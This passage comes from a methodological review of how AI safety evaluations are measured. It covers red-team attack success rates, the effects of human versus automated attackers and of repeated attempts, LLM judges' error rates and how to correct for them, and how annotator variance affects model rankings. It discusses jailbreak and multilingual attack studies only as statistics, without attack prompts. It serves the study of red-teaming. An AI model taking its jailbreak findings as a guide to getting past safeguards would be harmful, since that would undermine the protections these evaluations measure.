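Participants who were more sensitive to the bias recorded more successful attacks, with a correlation of 0.488. With only 20 participants, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.06 to 0.77. The reason for the correlation is also uncertain because participants judged their own attacks, of which they counted 52 of 82 as successes. Sensitive participants may have been better at provoking biased answers, or they may have noticed bias in answers that others would have passed. Having every participant judge the same set of conversations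 would help distinguish these explanations.

### Replacing the human attackers

Automated attackers allow a more direct test because researchers can keep the scenarios fixed and change only who attacks. *GPT-Red* (2026) took scenarios from the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe and replaced the human-written attacks with ones written by an AI model trained for red teaming. The model's average success rate was substantially higher than the human red teamers'.

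This is good evidence that a success rate depends on the attacker, but weaker evidence that AI is the better attacker in general. *GPT-Red* notes that people may find new scenarios or kinds of attack that the AI would not consider. Automated attackers can also make far more attempts than people, often by orders of magnitude according to *The Attacker Moves Second*, so a comparison needs to account for the number of attempts.

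Comparisons between expert and crowdsourced red teams need care because the two often work under different conditions. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined, experts had fewer limits on time and computing power than crowds did, and sometimes received versions of the model without its safeguards.

### Three public exercises that can't be compared

*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak et al., 2025) describes three large public exercises from late 2024 that the nonprofit Humane Intelligence helped run. The first was part of NIST's ARIA pilot. The second took place at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and information security, and the third was a challenge organised with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA).

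| | ARIA pilot | CAMLIS event | Singapore challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 457 people; open to any adult living in the US | Drawn from the 30 top scorers in the ARIA pilot | 54 experts from nine countries in person; over 300 people online |
| Time | Online, over September and October | In person, at a three-day conference | Half a day for the experts |
| Task | Break the safeguards of apps for TV, meals and travel | Break the safeguards of office software | Find cultural bias while acting as an ordinary user |
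| Incentive | A contest that served as a qualifier for CAMLIS | None described | Points for range, number and variety of prompts |
| Language | English instructions | No comparison of languages | English and a regional language |

The organisers selected the CAMLIS team for its high scores, so it would probably have reported a higher success rate than the ARIA team even against identical software. In the worked example, replacing a team in which 10% of members are skilled with one in which all are skilled raises the success rate from 8.5% to 40%. The two events also tested different software, so a difference between their results couldn't show which products were safer. Kennedy and colleagues give no success rates for any of the exercises.

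Attack success rates may also vary because red teamers count attacks differently. The ARIA pilot questionnaire (NIST, 2025) included questions about how many attacks red teamers had tried and how many had succeeded. One person might count a long conversation as a single attack, while another might count every message in it.

Even more differences would affect a comparison between ARIA and Singapore. ARIA instructed people to make the safeguards fail. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary*, Singapore's red teamers had to write as a well-meaning user would. The experts among them came from fields such as linguistics and sociology, and the scoring encouraged them to succeed with a single message. A lower success rate in Singapore could reflect gentler attacks, and a higher one could reflect greater expertise or an easier target.

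Comparing countries within the Singapore challenge is not much safer. The challenge had 54 experts from nine countries, an average of six per country. Japan's six came from universities, a research institute, a government body and an industry association, according to the University of Tokyo (2024). Each country's experts also chose the kinds of bias that mattered most there. A gap in results between Thailand and South Korea could therefore come from the models' handling of Thai and Korean, from the choice of topics, or from a few unusually good attackers.

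IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) reports that over 80 participants from 14 countries took part in Singapore's next round. They tested apps for data leaks instead of testing models for bias, so the results can't show whether models have improved since the previous round.

### Is it the language or the person?

The 2024 Singapore experts recorded 1,335 successes, 69.4% in regional languages and 30.6% in English. IMDA takes this as a sign that safeguards are weaker outside English, but acknowledges that the red teamers' command of each language influenced the result.

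Each country's team worked in both languages, so general skill is a less likely explanation than it would be with separate teams. But people may attack much more subtly in their first language than in their second. Also, 69.4% is the share of successes that were in regional languages, not the success rate in those languages. If the experts made 69.4% of their attempts in regional languages, their success rate was the same in both.

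*Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) compared how often human attackers and automatically translated prompts elicited harmful responses. Human attackers succeeded 75.8% of the time and the automated prompts 59.8%. The gap was larger in Afrikaans (89.4% versus 69.4%), while Kiswahili showed no significant difference.

Only one person worked in Kiswahili, so these results can't show whether human skill matters more in Afrikaans than in Kiswahili. Where several people worked in one language, their success rates varied, and a different Kiswahili speaker might have produced a gap as large as the one in Afrikaans. Separating the effect of the language from that of the attacker would take several attackers in each language, preferably including some who are equally fluent in both.

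## How much does an attack success rate depend on how success is judged?

The same attacks can have different success rates under different judges. One research team tested an attack method on two Anthropic models. When the team scored the results by fixed rules, the method succeeded 24% of the time on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When ChatGPT was the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%, which made Haiku look more vulnerable than Sonnet.

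In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) cite this case among others. They argue that comparisons of attack success rates are often poor grounds for calling one model safer, or one attack method better, than another.

### What does a success rate estimate?

A medical trial reports how many of its patients survived for three years, but doctors mostly want to know how future patients would fare. Chouldechova and colleagues treat an ASR the same way, as an estimate of how a model would respond to attacks beyond those in the test. Three things define the quantity it estimates:

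- The success criteria specify exactly which responses count as undesirable.
- The distribution of goals describes what attackers want from the model and how often they want it.
- The conditions cover the attackers' resources and information and the model's settings.

A real test approximates the ideal criteria with a judge and the distribution of goals with a list of perhaps a few hundred requests. It also needs a rule for combining attempts. Published success rates for automated attacks usually give the share of goals achieved, not the share of attempts that succeeded, and researchers often count a goal as achieved if any one of many attempts succeeded.

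On this account, comparing two rates is sound if it meets two conditions. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that the underlying quantities are worth comparing. Comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would fail this condition, however many patients took part. The second is measurement validity, which means that each test accurately measures the quantity it is meant to measure.

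Repeating the same protocol guarantees neither. If a developer has since trained a model on the test's requests, the test no longer measures what it did before. A fair comparison sometimes needs different protocols. For example, a test for toxic speech in Canada needs separate French and English material but a single definition of toxicity.

Technical choices that a protocol leaves open can also change the rate. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) ran one automated attack method against the same model in several ways that a careful researcher might have chosen. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, depending on details such as chat formatting and numerical precision. Each version used only 100 requests, so chance may explain part of the gap.

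### One attempt or the best of fifty?

Suppose each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is 1%, the chance is about 39% for 50 attempts and 98% for 392.

One of the published comparisons that Chouldechova and colleagues examined reported that the study's own attack method succeeded on 89% of requests and a rival method on 31%. The study's researchers judged one response per request for the rival. For their own method, they collected 392 responses per request and had a scoring program pick the most promising one for the judge. Their method may be better, but these figures can't establish that because it had many more attempts at each request.

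To see how much the extra attempts mattered, Chouldechova and colleagues repeated part of the study on Meta's older Llama 2 13B Chat model. They tested 49 settings that control how the model picks its words, and collected 49 responses to each of 100 requests under each setting. The average success rate of a single response stayed near 20% under almost all settings. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 attempts rose as the settings made the responses more varied.

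More variety lowered the chance of success for many requests but raised it from almost zero to slightly above zero for others. These changes roughly cancel out in the average success rate for one attempt, but over 49 attempts, even a small chance per attempt often leads to at least one success.

The spread of chances across goals therefore matters as well as their average. In each row below, a single attempt succeeds 1% of the time on average over 100 goals:

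| Chance of success per attempt | Goals achieved with 1 attempt each | With 50 attempts each |
|---|---|---|
| 1% for every goal | 1% | 39% |
| 10% for ten goals, zero for the rest | 1% | 10% |
| 100% for one goal, zero for the rest | 1% | 1% |

The ranking of two attack methods can reverse as the number of attempts grows. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two methods against GPT-4.1 mini. The method with the lower success rate on a single attempt had the higher rate by 15 attempts.

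They also offer a way to predict the rate for many attempts from a smaller test. They assume that the chances for different goals follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. If a test with n attempts per goal has already given a success rate, the prediction for a larger number N is

ASR(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR(n)) × (n / N)^α

The number α is estimated from the fitted curve. It is small when many goals have a chance of success close to zero, in which case extra attempts raise the success rate slowly. For example, if attackers achieve 60% of goals within 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the formula predicts 84% for 1,000 attempts. Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per goal to predict the rate at 1,000, with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler baseline. The method assumes that attempts are independent, which suits automated attacks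 better than human attackers, who learn from earlier attempts.

Repeated attempts can also make an attack method look more sophisticated than it is. A large study of 17 methods counted the best of about 50 attempts for each method, but tried the plain requests only once as a baseline. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same plain requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each and got at least one success on 83% of them. The best of the 17 methods had reached 88% on that model, and most of the others less than 60%. The two teams used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a baseline with as many attempts as the methods had would clearly have been much higher.

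### Are the requests harmful?

A high success rate may also mean that the requests were harmless. In the study of 17 methods, researchers wrote 160 requests, ten for each of 16 categories that AI companies' usage policies restrict. The models complied with 31% to 52% of them without any attack. Some of the requests were for tips on adult dating apps or an explanation of how adult websites charge for subscriptions. Chouldechova and colleagues say no reasonable reading of the policies would forbid these.

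They also checked whether helpful answers to the ten requests about political activities would break OpenAI's policy. One clearly would, two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. Several requests asked only whether the model could do something, such as write campaign materials. The original study had reported success rates above 80% in this category and treated them as a sign that OpenAI's models failed to follow the company's own rules.

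Attack success rates are also hard to compare across categories, because nobody has checked that the requests in each category are equally hard to refuse. The requests about crime, for example, might be harder to refuse than those about hate speech. If the requests came from real use of the model, a difference between categories would at least show in which ones users most often get undesirable responses.

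### How do a judge's mistakes change the rate?

Even with suitable requests, a judge can miss a successful attack or count a failed one as successful. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful attacks that the judge counts as successful, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it counts as successful.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 attacks on model A succeed, and the judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05. The judge counts 45 of the 50 successes and, on average, 47.5 of the 950 failures. The observed rate is therefore 9.25%, almost double the true 5%, and more than half of the apparent successes are false. In general,

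observed ASR = TPR × true ASR + FPR × (1 − true ASR)

Now suppose the same judge scores model B, whose responses are harder to recognise as harmful but rarely cause false alarms:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True ASR | 5% | 10% |
| True-positive rate | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| False-positive rate | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Observed ASR | 9.25% | 6.9% |

Attacks succeed twice as often against Model B, yet it looks safer. Running more attacks would not correct the ranking, because the judge's mistakes bias each model's measured success rate differently.

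A judge that is equally accurate on two models can still make one look more vulnerable than the other. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks on each model truly succeed half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. The judge's true positive rate is 0.76 and its false positive rate 0.16 on one model, which gives an observed success rate of 46%. On the other model, the rates are 0.90 and 0.30, which gives 60%.

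A judge overstates the attack success rate when the true rate is below a certain point and understates it when the true rate is above that point. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that this point, where false alarms and misses cancel, equals the FPR divided by the sum of the FPR and the miss rate (1 − TPR). It is 33% for model A's figures and 2.4% for model B's. False alarms therefore matter most for well-defended models, where almost all attacks fail.

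A judge's false alarms matter even more when researchers count an attack as successful if any one of many attempts works. Beyer and colleagues point out that every extra attempt gives the judge another chance to raise a false alarm. If a judge wrongly flagged 1% of harmless responses at random, a model that never misbehaved would appear to fail on 39% of goals after 50 attempts each. The real inflation is probably smaller, since a judge that correctly marks one refusal as harmless will tend to do the same for similar ones.

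*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) suggests that this problem is large in practice. The researchers collected human labels for 6,642 responses to attacks on four models. They multiplied each attack method's success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that people also considered harmful. In one comparison, this adjustment moved the method with the highest success rate to last place. That method could make up to 10,000 attempts per request.

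That adjustment is rough because it leaves out successes the judge missed and treats every goal as if it depended on a single flagged response. A goal with ten flagged responses is more likely to have at least one real success than a goal with one, so the paper recommends collecting several flagged responses before declaring an attack successful.

The same study reports that four automated judges were right only slightly more often than a coin flip. One judge's accuracy on plain requests was 45% for responses from one model and 58% for those from another. But people had labelled only responses that a fifth judge had flagged, and the researchers balanced the harmful and harmless ones. These figures therefore describe accuracy on hard cases, and accuracy over all responses would be higher because most are obvious refusals.

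Beyer and colleagues found a case where human checking changed a conclusion. An automated judge had scored how OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet responded to 313 harmful requests. As Beyer and colleagues read the published chart, o1 responded safely to 87.5% and Claude to 78.9%, a gap that chance would rarely produce (p ≈ 0.004). When people checked the responses, the figures were 92% and 90%, a gap that chance could easily produce (p ≈ 0.38). The automated judge had underestimated Claude's rate of safe responses by more than o1's. The original paper also had evidence from larger internal tests, so its overall finding that o1 was safer didn't depend on this comparison.

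### Can researchers correct for the mistakes?

If researchers know a judge's error rates, they can solve the formula for the true rate:

true ASR = (observed ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This gives (0.0925 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 5% for model A and (0.069 − 0.01) / 0.59 = 10% for model B. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits the method to Rogan and Gladen (1978). Medical researchers use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test.

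The correction requires a judge that flags successful attacks more often than failed ones. If the TPR and FPR are equal, the denominator is zero, and the judge's verdicts carry no information about whether an attack succeeded. If they are close, dividing by a small number magnifies errors in the estimates.

Researchers also need human labels to estimate the error rates. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, about 200 labelled responses are enough for a confidence interval less than 10 percentage points wide. That is too wide when attacks rarely succeed. Suppose the judge wrongly counts ten of 200 failed attacks on model A as successes. The estimated FPR is 5%, but the true value could easily be anywhere from 2% to 8%. The corrected ASR could then be anywhere from 1.5% to 8.2%, even if everything else were known exactly.

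Estimating the judge's true positive rate (TPR) is even harder, because successful attacks are rare. Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 responses by hand. If 5% of attacks truly succeed, a random sample of 100 would include only about five successes. Researchers would find successes faster by labelling more of the responses that the judge flagged, but they must also sample unflagged responses to estimate how many successes the judge misses.

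The judge's error rates must also be specific to the model being tested. If researchers average the judge's rates for models A and B, giving a TPR of 0.75 and an FPR of 0.03, and use those averages for both models, the corrected attack success rates are 8.7% for A and 5.4% for B. The correction leaves the models in the wrong order and widens the gap between them.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found the same failure in real data, though with answers to biology questions instead of attacks. Google's Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, but an AI judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A correction using shared error rates widened that estimated deficit to 33 points (95% interval, 19 to 49).

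Correcting each model with its own error rates removed the false confidence, but the interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. It was this wide because the judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, so the correction divided by only about 0.09. A different method, which relies more on the human labels when the judge is poor, correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated the lead about threefold. Fiedler recommends estimating a judge's error rates separately for each model before sharing them across models, and making weaker claims when the rates are poor or differ between models.

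### Eight judges, one set of responses

*What Counts as Attack Success?* reviewed 76 red-teaming papers. Of these, 66 reported a success rate, but only five defined harm in their own terms. Another 23 took a definition from earlier work, 18 left the definition to an existing model, and 23 gave none.

*What Counts as Attack Success?* measured the effect of the judge by scoring the same 2,080 responses with eight automated judges. The researchers collected the responses by running two automated attack methods on two older Meta models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, with the same 520 harmful requests each time. One judge counted any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success. Three were ready-made classifiers, and four used GPT-4o with different instructions.

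One of the authors also labelled the 1,040 responses to the first attack method and counted 48 as successes, 22 from Llama 2 and 26 from Llama 3. These are the results for that method:

| Judge | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Successes missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 4.2% | 5.0% | – | – |
| Refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 21 | 6 |
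| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 35 | 45 |
| GPT-4o, 1–5 score, no stated criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 16 | 16 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, no stated criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% | 10 | 12 |
| GPT-4o, 0–10 score, stated criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | 7 | 24 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, stated criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9 | 8 |

The judges all agreed on 928 of the 1,040 responses, but almost all of those were failed attacks. They split on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 successes.

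The HarmBench classifier labeled attacks as successful more often on Llama 2, while OpenAI Moderation did so more often on Llama 3. The human labels showed no clear difference between the models (p = 0.66). Only the OpenAI Moderation difference remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests.

The study's figures are detailed enough to work out each judge's mistakes by model:

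| Judge and model | Successes counted | Failures counted as successes |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier, Llama 2 | 17 of 22 | 6 of 498 |
| HarmBench classifier, Llama 3 | 10 of 26 | 0 of 494 |
| OpenAI Moderation, Llama 2 | 7 of 22 | 11 of 498 |
| OpenAI Moderation, Llama 3 | 6 of 26 | 34 of 494 |

The HarmBench classifier made Llama 3 look safer than Llama 2, mainly because it missed more of the successful attacks on Llama 3. OpenAI Moderation made Llama 3 look less safe because it produced three times as many false positives for it as for Llama 2. OpenAI Moderation correctly identified fewer successful attacks on Llama 3 than on Llama 2, even though the success rate it reported for Llama 3 was more than twice as high.

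The second attack method succeeded far more often than the first under every judge, but the gap between them ranged from 58 to 91 percentage points. The second method succeeded on 66% to 97% of requests, depending on the judge and model.

The cutoff score for counting an attack as successful can affect the success rate as much as the choice of judge. When GPT-4o scored harm from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 or more gave a success rate of 4.6%, while counting only a 5, as some published studies do, gave 1.3%. For the judge with a 0–10 scale, the rate ranged only from 5.6% to 6.2% under different cutoffs, because most of its scores were close to 0 or 10.

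All the human labels came from one person, who wrote the criterion after a pilot round and fixed it before labelling. The last two columns of the first table therefore measure disagreement with that person. Another annotator might have set a different threshold for success, as reviewers often did in Anthropic's 2022 exercise. Ten more successes among the 1,040 responses would have raised the overall human rate from 4.6% to 5.6%. Any claim about which judge is best depends on these labels, but the judges contradict one another regardless of them.

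### Different criteria or mistakes?

Some of the disagreement would remain even if every judge applied its own criterion perfectly, because different definitions of harm can support different verdicts. The annotator counted instructions for serious crimes such as hacking as a success even if they wouldn't work, but counted fake news only if it could plausibly cause harm. When Llama 3 answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates, two of the classifiers flagged the story as violent, while the HarmBench classifier and one version of GPT-4o treated it as parody.

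OpenAI Moderation disagreed with the annotator partly because it applies a different criterion and partly because it made mistakes. It has no category for misinformation, and 23 of its 35 misses were responses to requests for misinformation. Of the 34 Llama 3 responses that it flagged against the annotator's judgement, 32 contained a refusal phrase, and most of those were responses to requests about bombs or other weapons. Counting a refusal as a successful attack is a mistake under any sensible criterion. OpenAI Moderation takes only the response as input, and seems to have flagged these refusals because they mentioned bombs.

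Researchers can correct for a judge's mistakes if they know its error rates, but when judges use different criteria, researchers first have to decide what they want to measure. *What Counts as Attack Success?* recommends stating that choice, reporting the judge's instructions, version and cutoff, and considering a second judge. Agreement between judges is only limited evidence that they are right, though. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges were nearly unanimous about some kinds of request but consistently disagreed with the human labels.

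The correction formula treats every departure from the human labels as an error, even when the judge is applying a different criterion, so the error rates depend on the mix of requests. Suppose a judge ignores misinformation but otherwise matches the human labels. Its TPR would be 40% in a test where misinformation makes up 60% of the successful attacks, and 100% in a test without misinformation. Researchers who used the 40% figure to correct the second test's results would report a success rate 2.5 times the true rate.

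## How can the variation be split into its sources?

An attack success rate depends on the model, the attackers and the judge, and a helpfulness score depends on the model, the questions and the annotators. Generalizability theory is a statistical method that estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from each source. Lee Cronbach and colleagues set it out in 1972 for tests of people, and in AI evaluation the models take the place of the test-takers.

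### A score as a sum of effects

Suppose several annotators score several systems' answers to the same questions. The theory treats each score as an overall average plus seven effects:

score = average + system + item + rater + system×item + system×rater + item×rater + remainder

A multiplication sign marks an interaction, where a particular combination raises or lowers the score beyond the separate effects of its parts. The last column of the table below shows how each effect matters when comparing systems in a crossed design.

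| Effect | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| System | Model A answers better than model B | The difference the evaluation is meant to find |
| Item | A question is hard for every model | Cancels out |
| Rater | An annotator is severe with everyone | Cancels out |
| System×item | Model A is unusually good at one question | Error, which more items reduce |
| System×rater | An annotator likes model A's chatty style | Error, which only more raters reduce |
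| Item×rater | An annotator is strict about medical questions | Cancels out |
| Remainder | An annotator misreads one answer | Error, which more of either reduces |

The variance component of an effect measures how widely that effect varies, for example how much annotators differ in severity. The rater and item effects cancel out only when all the systems share the same conditions (*Agent Evaluation Reliability*, 2026).

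Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter, combines the components into a reliability coefficient, G:

G = σ²(s) / [σ²(s) + σ²(si)/nᵢ + σ²(sr)/nᵣ + σ²(rem)/(nᵢ × nᵣ)]

Here σ²(s) is the variance of the real differences between systems, and the other three variances are for the system×item interaction, the system×rater interaction and the remainder. The evaluation has nᵢ items and nᵣ raters. G is the share of the variation in the systems' average scores that comes from real differences. It ranges from 0 to 1, and researchers often aim for 0.8. The system×rater variance is divided only by the number of raters, so adding items does not reduce that term.

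The occasion, or when the ratings are made, can also be a source of variation, with its own effect and interactions. If all the ratings take place in one week, the effect of an annotator's bad mood that week is indistinguishable from lasting severity.

### Which designs can separate the effects?

Researchers can estimate an effect only if the design lets it vary separately from the others.

| Who rates what | Effects that stay mixed |
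|---|---|
| One rater scores everything | A system's quality and that rater's taste for it |
| Each system has its own group of raters | A rater's severity and their taste for that system |
| Each rater scores every system, on their own set of items | An item's difficulty and the rater's reaction to it; system×item and the remainder |
| Every rater scores every system on every item, once | Three-way interactions and slips |
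| The same, repeated on another occasion | None of the above |

The third design isolates a rater's preference for a system without requiring every rater to score every item. It is popular in machine translation. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025), for example, used a version of it to limit rater bias while dividing the texts among eight or ten annotators.

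Even a fully crossed design can't separate the three-way interaction from one-off scoring errors if it collects only one score per combination. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, therefore treats its highest-order interaction as error. Scoring each combination more than once would separate the two.

### An audit of three annotators

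*Two Emojis of Difference* (Sadab and Sakhawat, 2026) applied this method to a benchmark the pair had built. Eight language models each summed up the emotion of a sentence in one to five emojis. Three fluent Bangla speakers each rated every model's emojis for 290 Bangla sentences on a five-point scale, giving 6,960 ratings in a fully crossed design.

Gemma 3 27B came first with an average of 3.67, and Grok 4 Fast came last with 3.33. To check whether such gaps could be chance, an analysis of variance divides the variation between systems by an error term, which measures how much variation to expect if the systems were equally good. The ratio, F, is around 1 when the systems don't differ. In this audit, the result depended entirely on the error term:

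| Error term | F | p |
|---|---|---|
| Remainder | 18.62 | below 10⁻¹⁶ |
| System×rater | 0.59 | 0.76 |

The same ratings can give a result that is reliable for the annotators who took part but not for annotators in general. Suppose three annotators compare systems A and B on hundreds of sentences. The first prefers A by 0.6 points, the second prefers B by 0.3, and the third prefers A by 0.3, so A leads by 0.2 on average. Hundreds of sentences are enough to estimate each annotator's preference precisely, so the same three people would almost certainly put A ahead again on new sentences. But the average of three preferences this far apart has a standard error of about 0.26, so three other people could easily put B ahead.

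The right error term therefore depends on which raters the result is meant to apply to. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) treats its raters as random because they stand for a larger universe of possible raters, so the system×rater error term is the right one. If a company's three-person review board makes every decision, its members are the only raters who matter. Most published evaluations make claims about models in general, and few readers are interested in the opinions of the particular annotators.

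The usual analysis averages the annotators' scores and then tests each pair of systems across sentences. This method found significant differences in 19 of the 28 pairs, but Sadab and Sakhawat found none when they treated each annotator as one observation. All three annotators agreed on the better system in only five pairs, fewer than the roughly seven expected by chance. Removing a single annotator changed which system came first for two of the three annotators, and Claude 3 Haiku ranked first when one annotator was removed and last when another was.

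The annotators' ratings differed partly because some of them preferred longer answers, with length counted in emojis. One annotator's ratings rose by 0.33 points for each extra emoji, another's rose by 0.09, and the third's didn't rise. The systems' answers averaged between 2.6 and 5 emojis, so an annotator who liked long answers favoured the systems that produced them. When only answers with equal numbers of emojis were compared, Gemini 2.0 Flash moved from sixth place to first.

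In this crossed design, the largest rater effect was a difference in severity, which did not affect the ranking. The three annotators' average ratings were 2.86, 3.31 and 4.35, and these differences accounted for 29% of the variance in ratings, excluding the systems' main effect. The system×rater component, calculated from the published figures, was only about 3.5%, but it was enough to overturn the ranking.

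### How many annotators would be enough?

Sadab and Sakhawat use the formula above to estimate the reliability of their ranking at 0.336. They calculate that reaching 0.8 would take 27 annotators with the same 290 sentences, and reaching 0.9 would take 70. Adding sentences can't make up for having too few annotators, because the formula gives at most 0.35 for three annotators, even with unlimited sentences.

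The figure of 27 is optimistic because the calculation treats all the variance among the eight systems' averages, about 0.012, as real differences between systems. But the tastes of three annotators would by themselves produce a variance of about 0.023. Stanford AIMS Lab warns of this mistake in general terms, since noisy estimates are always more spread out than the true values behind them. The standard method subtracts the noise, which here leaves a negative variance estimate. Researchers conventionally set such estimates to zero, as *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* does. On that estimate, the systems don't differ, and no number of annotators could rank them reliably.

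Three annotators are also too few to establish that the systems are equal. A rough 95% interval from the published F-ratio runs from no real differences between the systems to differences large enough that eight annotators would reach 0.8. The audit is much better evidence that three annotators were too few than that 27 would be enough.

How the ratings are divided matters as much as how many there are. These are the formula's results for 6,960 ratings of eight systems, using the audit's own components, including its generous figure for the systems:

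| Division of the work | Reliability |
|---|---|
| 3 annotators, all rating the same 290 sentences | 0.34 |
| 29 annotators, all rating the same 30 sentences | 0.66 |
| 29 annotators, each rating 30 different sentences | 0.79 |

For other tasks, the number depends on how the variance of raters' tastes compares with the variance of real quality. If there are enough items to ignore the other terms, a reliability of 0.8 requires

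number of raters = 4 × σ²(sr) / σ²(s)

Four raters are enough if tastes vary as much as quality does, and one is enough if tastes vary a quarter as much. In the emoji audit, tastes varied 5.7 times as much as quality even on the generous figure, so it would need 23 raters. The other four raters are needed because the number of sentences is limited.

Sadab and Sakhawat recommend estimating these components with a small crossed pilot before collecting more data. Because the interval above is so wide, the pilot would need more than three annotators to be very useful, but far fewer than 290 sentences would be enough.

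### Why do raters matter more on some tasks?

Emoji summaries are an extreme case. They have no right answer, the eight models scored similarly, and the annotators agreed on individual ratings barely more than chance would predict (alpha 0.014). The researchers also caution that they audited only one benchmark, with three university-educated annotators of similar age.

Disagreement over single items can be much less damaging. In *VibeVideoBench* (2026), three panels of judges scored 1,927 videos from nine AI systems. When comparing two videos of the same task, any two panels agreed on the order only 66% to 70% of the time, yet their rankings of the nine systems correlated at 0.95 to 0.98. One panel was especially harsh on weak systems, which is a system×rater effect, but such harshness widens the gaps between systems without reversing their order.

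Raters hardly differed in a study of statistical programming. Song, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Evaluation of Large Language Models in Statistical Programming*, had nine raters score code that three models wrote for 207 tasks. The variance between raters was 0.0014, which means one rater typically differed from another by a few hundredths of a point on a five-point scale. The residual variance was much larger, at 2.8027.

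Several features of the study help explain this. The raters trained together, and depending on the criterion they could consult verified code, a log of errors or the program's output. Quality controllers then reviewed the scores and resolved inconsistencies, which may have removed some differences between raters. Each group of three raters also scored its own set of criteria, so if a whole group scored harshly, the analysis would attribute its low scores to harder criteria.

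At the other end, Edgell, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) report in *L2-Bench*, a benchmark for language teaching, that differences in rater severity accounted for 27% to 33% of the variance in ratings by 221 education practitioners from 45 countries. The practitioners rated how authentic the benchmark's tasks were and whether its scoring criteria were adequate, so the figure is weak evidence of how they would differ in rating a model's answers.

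| Study | Material | Raters | Severity's share of variance | Measured taste for a system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadab and Sakhawat | Emoji summaries | 3 | 29% | Yes |
| Song and colleagues | Statistical code | 9 | 0.05% | No |
| Edgell and colleagues | Benchmark tasks and criteria | 221 | 27–33% | No |

The shares are only roughly comparable, because each analysis divides by a different total. Song and colleagues, for example, included no effect for the task, so the large differences between easy and hard tasks ended up in the residual and made the raters' share look smaller. Edgell and colleagues likewise included no effect for the item, so their model can't separate shared judgements of quality from personal taste and slips, although they read the residual as evidence that practitioners recognised the same underlying quality.

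A more serious limitation is that severity is the only rater effect in both models. Severity cancels out in a crossed comparison, and the emoji audit shows how badly a far smaller component can affect results. Low severity variance doesn't guarantee a clear ranking. In the programming study, the three models' average total scores, out of 50, were within 0.7 points of one another, and none of the differences was significant.

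The studies can't show what caused the contrast, because they differed in training, quality control and the variety of people they recruited, as well as in the task. The task is an obvious explanation, since code either runs or fails, while authenticity is a matter of opinion.

Better evidence comes from having the same people rate different qualities of the same material. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) asked crowdworkers to rate 18 qualities of 200 conversations in which one person recommended films to another. Their analysis covered the 117 people whose work passed quality checks, and included effects for both the conversation and the rater. A single rating's reliability, the share of its variance that came from real differences between conversations, was 0.30 for accuracy and 0.12 for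 humanness. Averaging about five ratings raised these figures to 0.69 and 0.41.

The reliability of ratings therefore depends on which quality people are rating, even when the people, material and scale stay the same. Whether an answer can be checked can't fully explain the difference, because satisfaction ratings were as reliable as accuracy ratings. Ratings of many qualities rose and fell together, which suggests that people were often reporting one general impression of the conversation.

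A simpler model without a rater effect gave a reliability of zero for 17 of the 18 qualities. Müller and colleagues attribute this to differences in rater severity, but that is doubtful because severity lowers reliability in both models. Such differences also lower Krippendorff's alpha, yet alpha was close to the other model's higher figures, so the zeros may come from a problem in fitting the simpler model.

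Reliability also depends on which systems are compared. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) found that annotators agreed more when the comparison included only the most distinct systems, but not when it included only the best ones. This fits the formula, in which larger real differences between systems raise reliability even if the raters stay the same. A panel large enough to separate a good model from a poor one may be too small to separate two good ones.

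### What is another rating from the same person worth?

Ratings from one person tend to resemble one another, which statisticians call clustering. The formula for annotators who share working conditions, which divides the number of ratings by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, also applies to this clustering. Here, n is the number of ratings each person gives and ρ is the correlation between two ratings by the same person.

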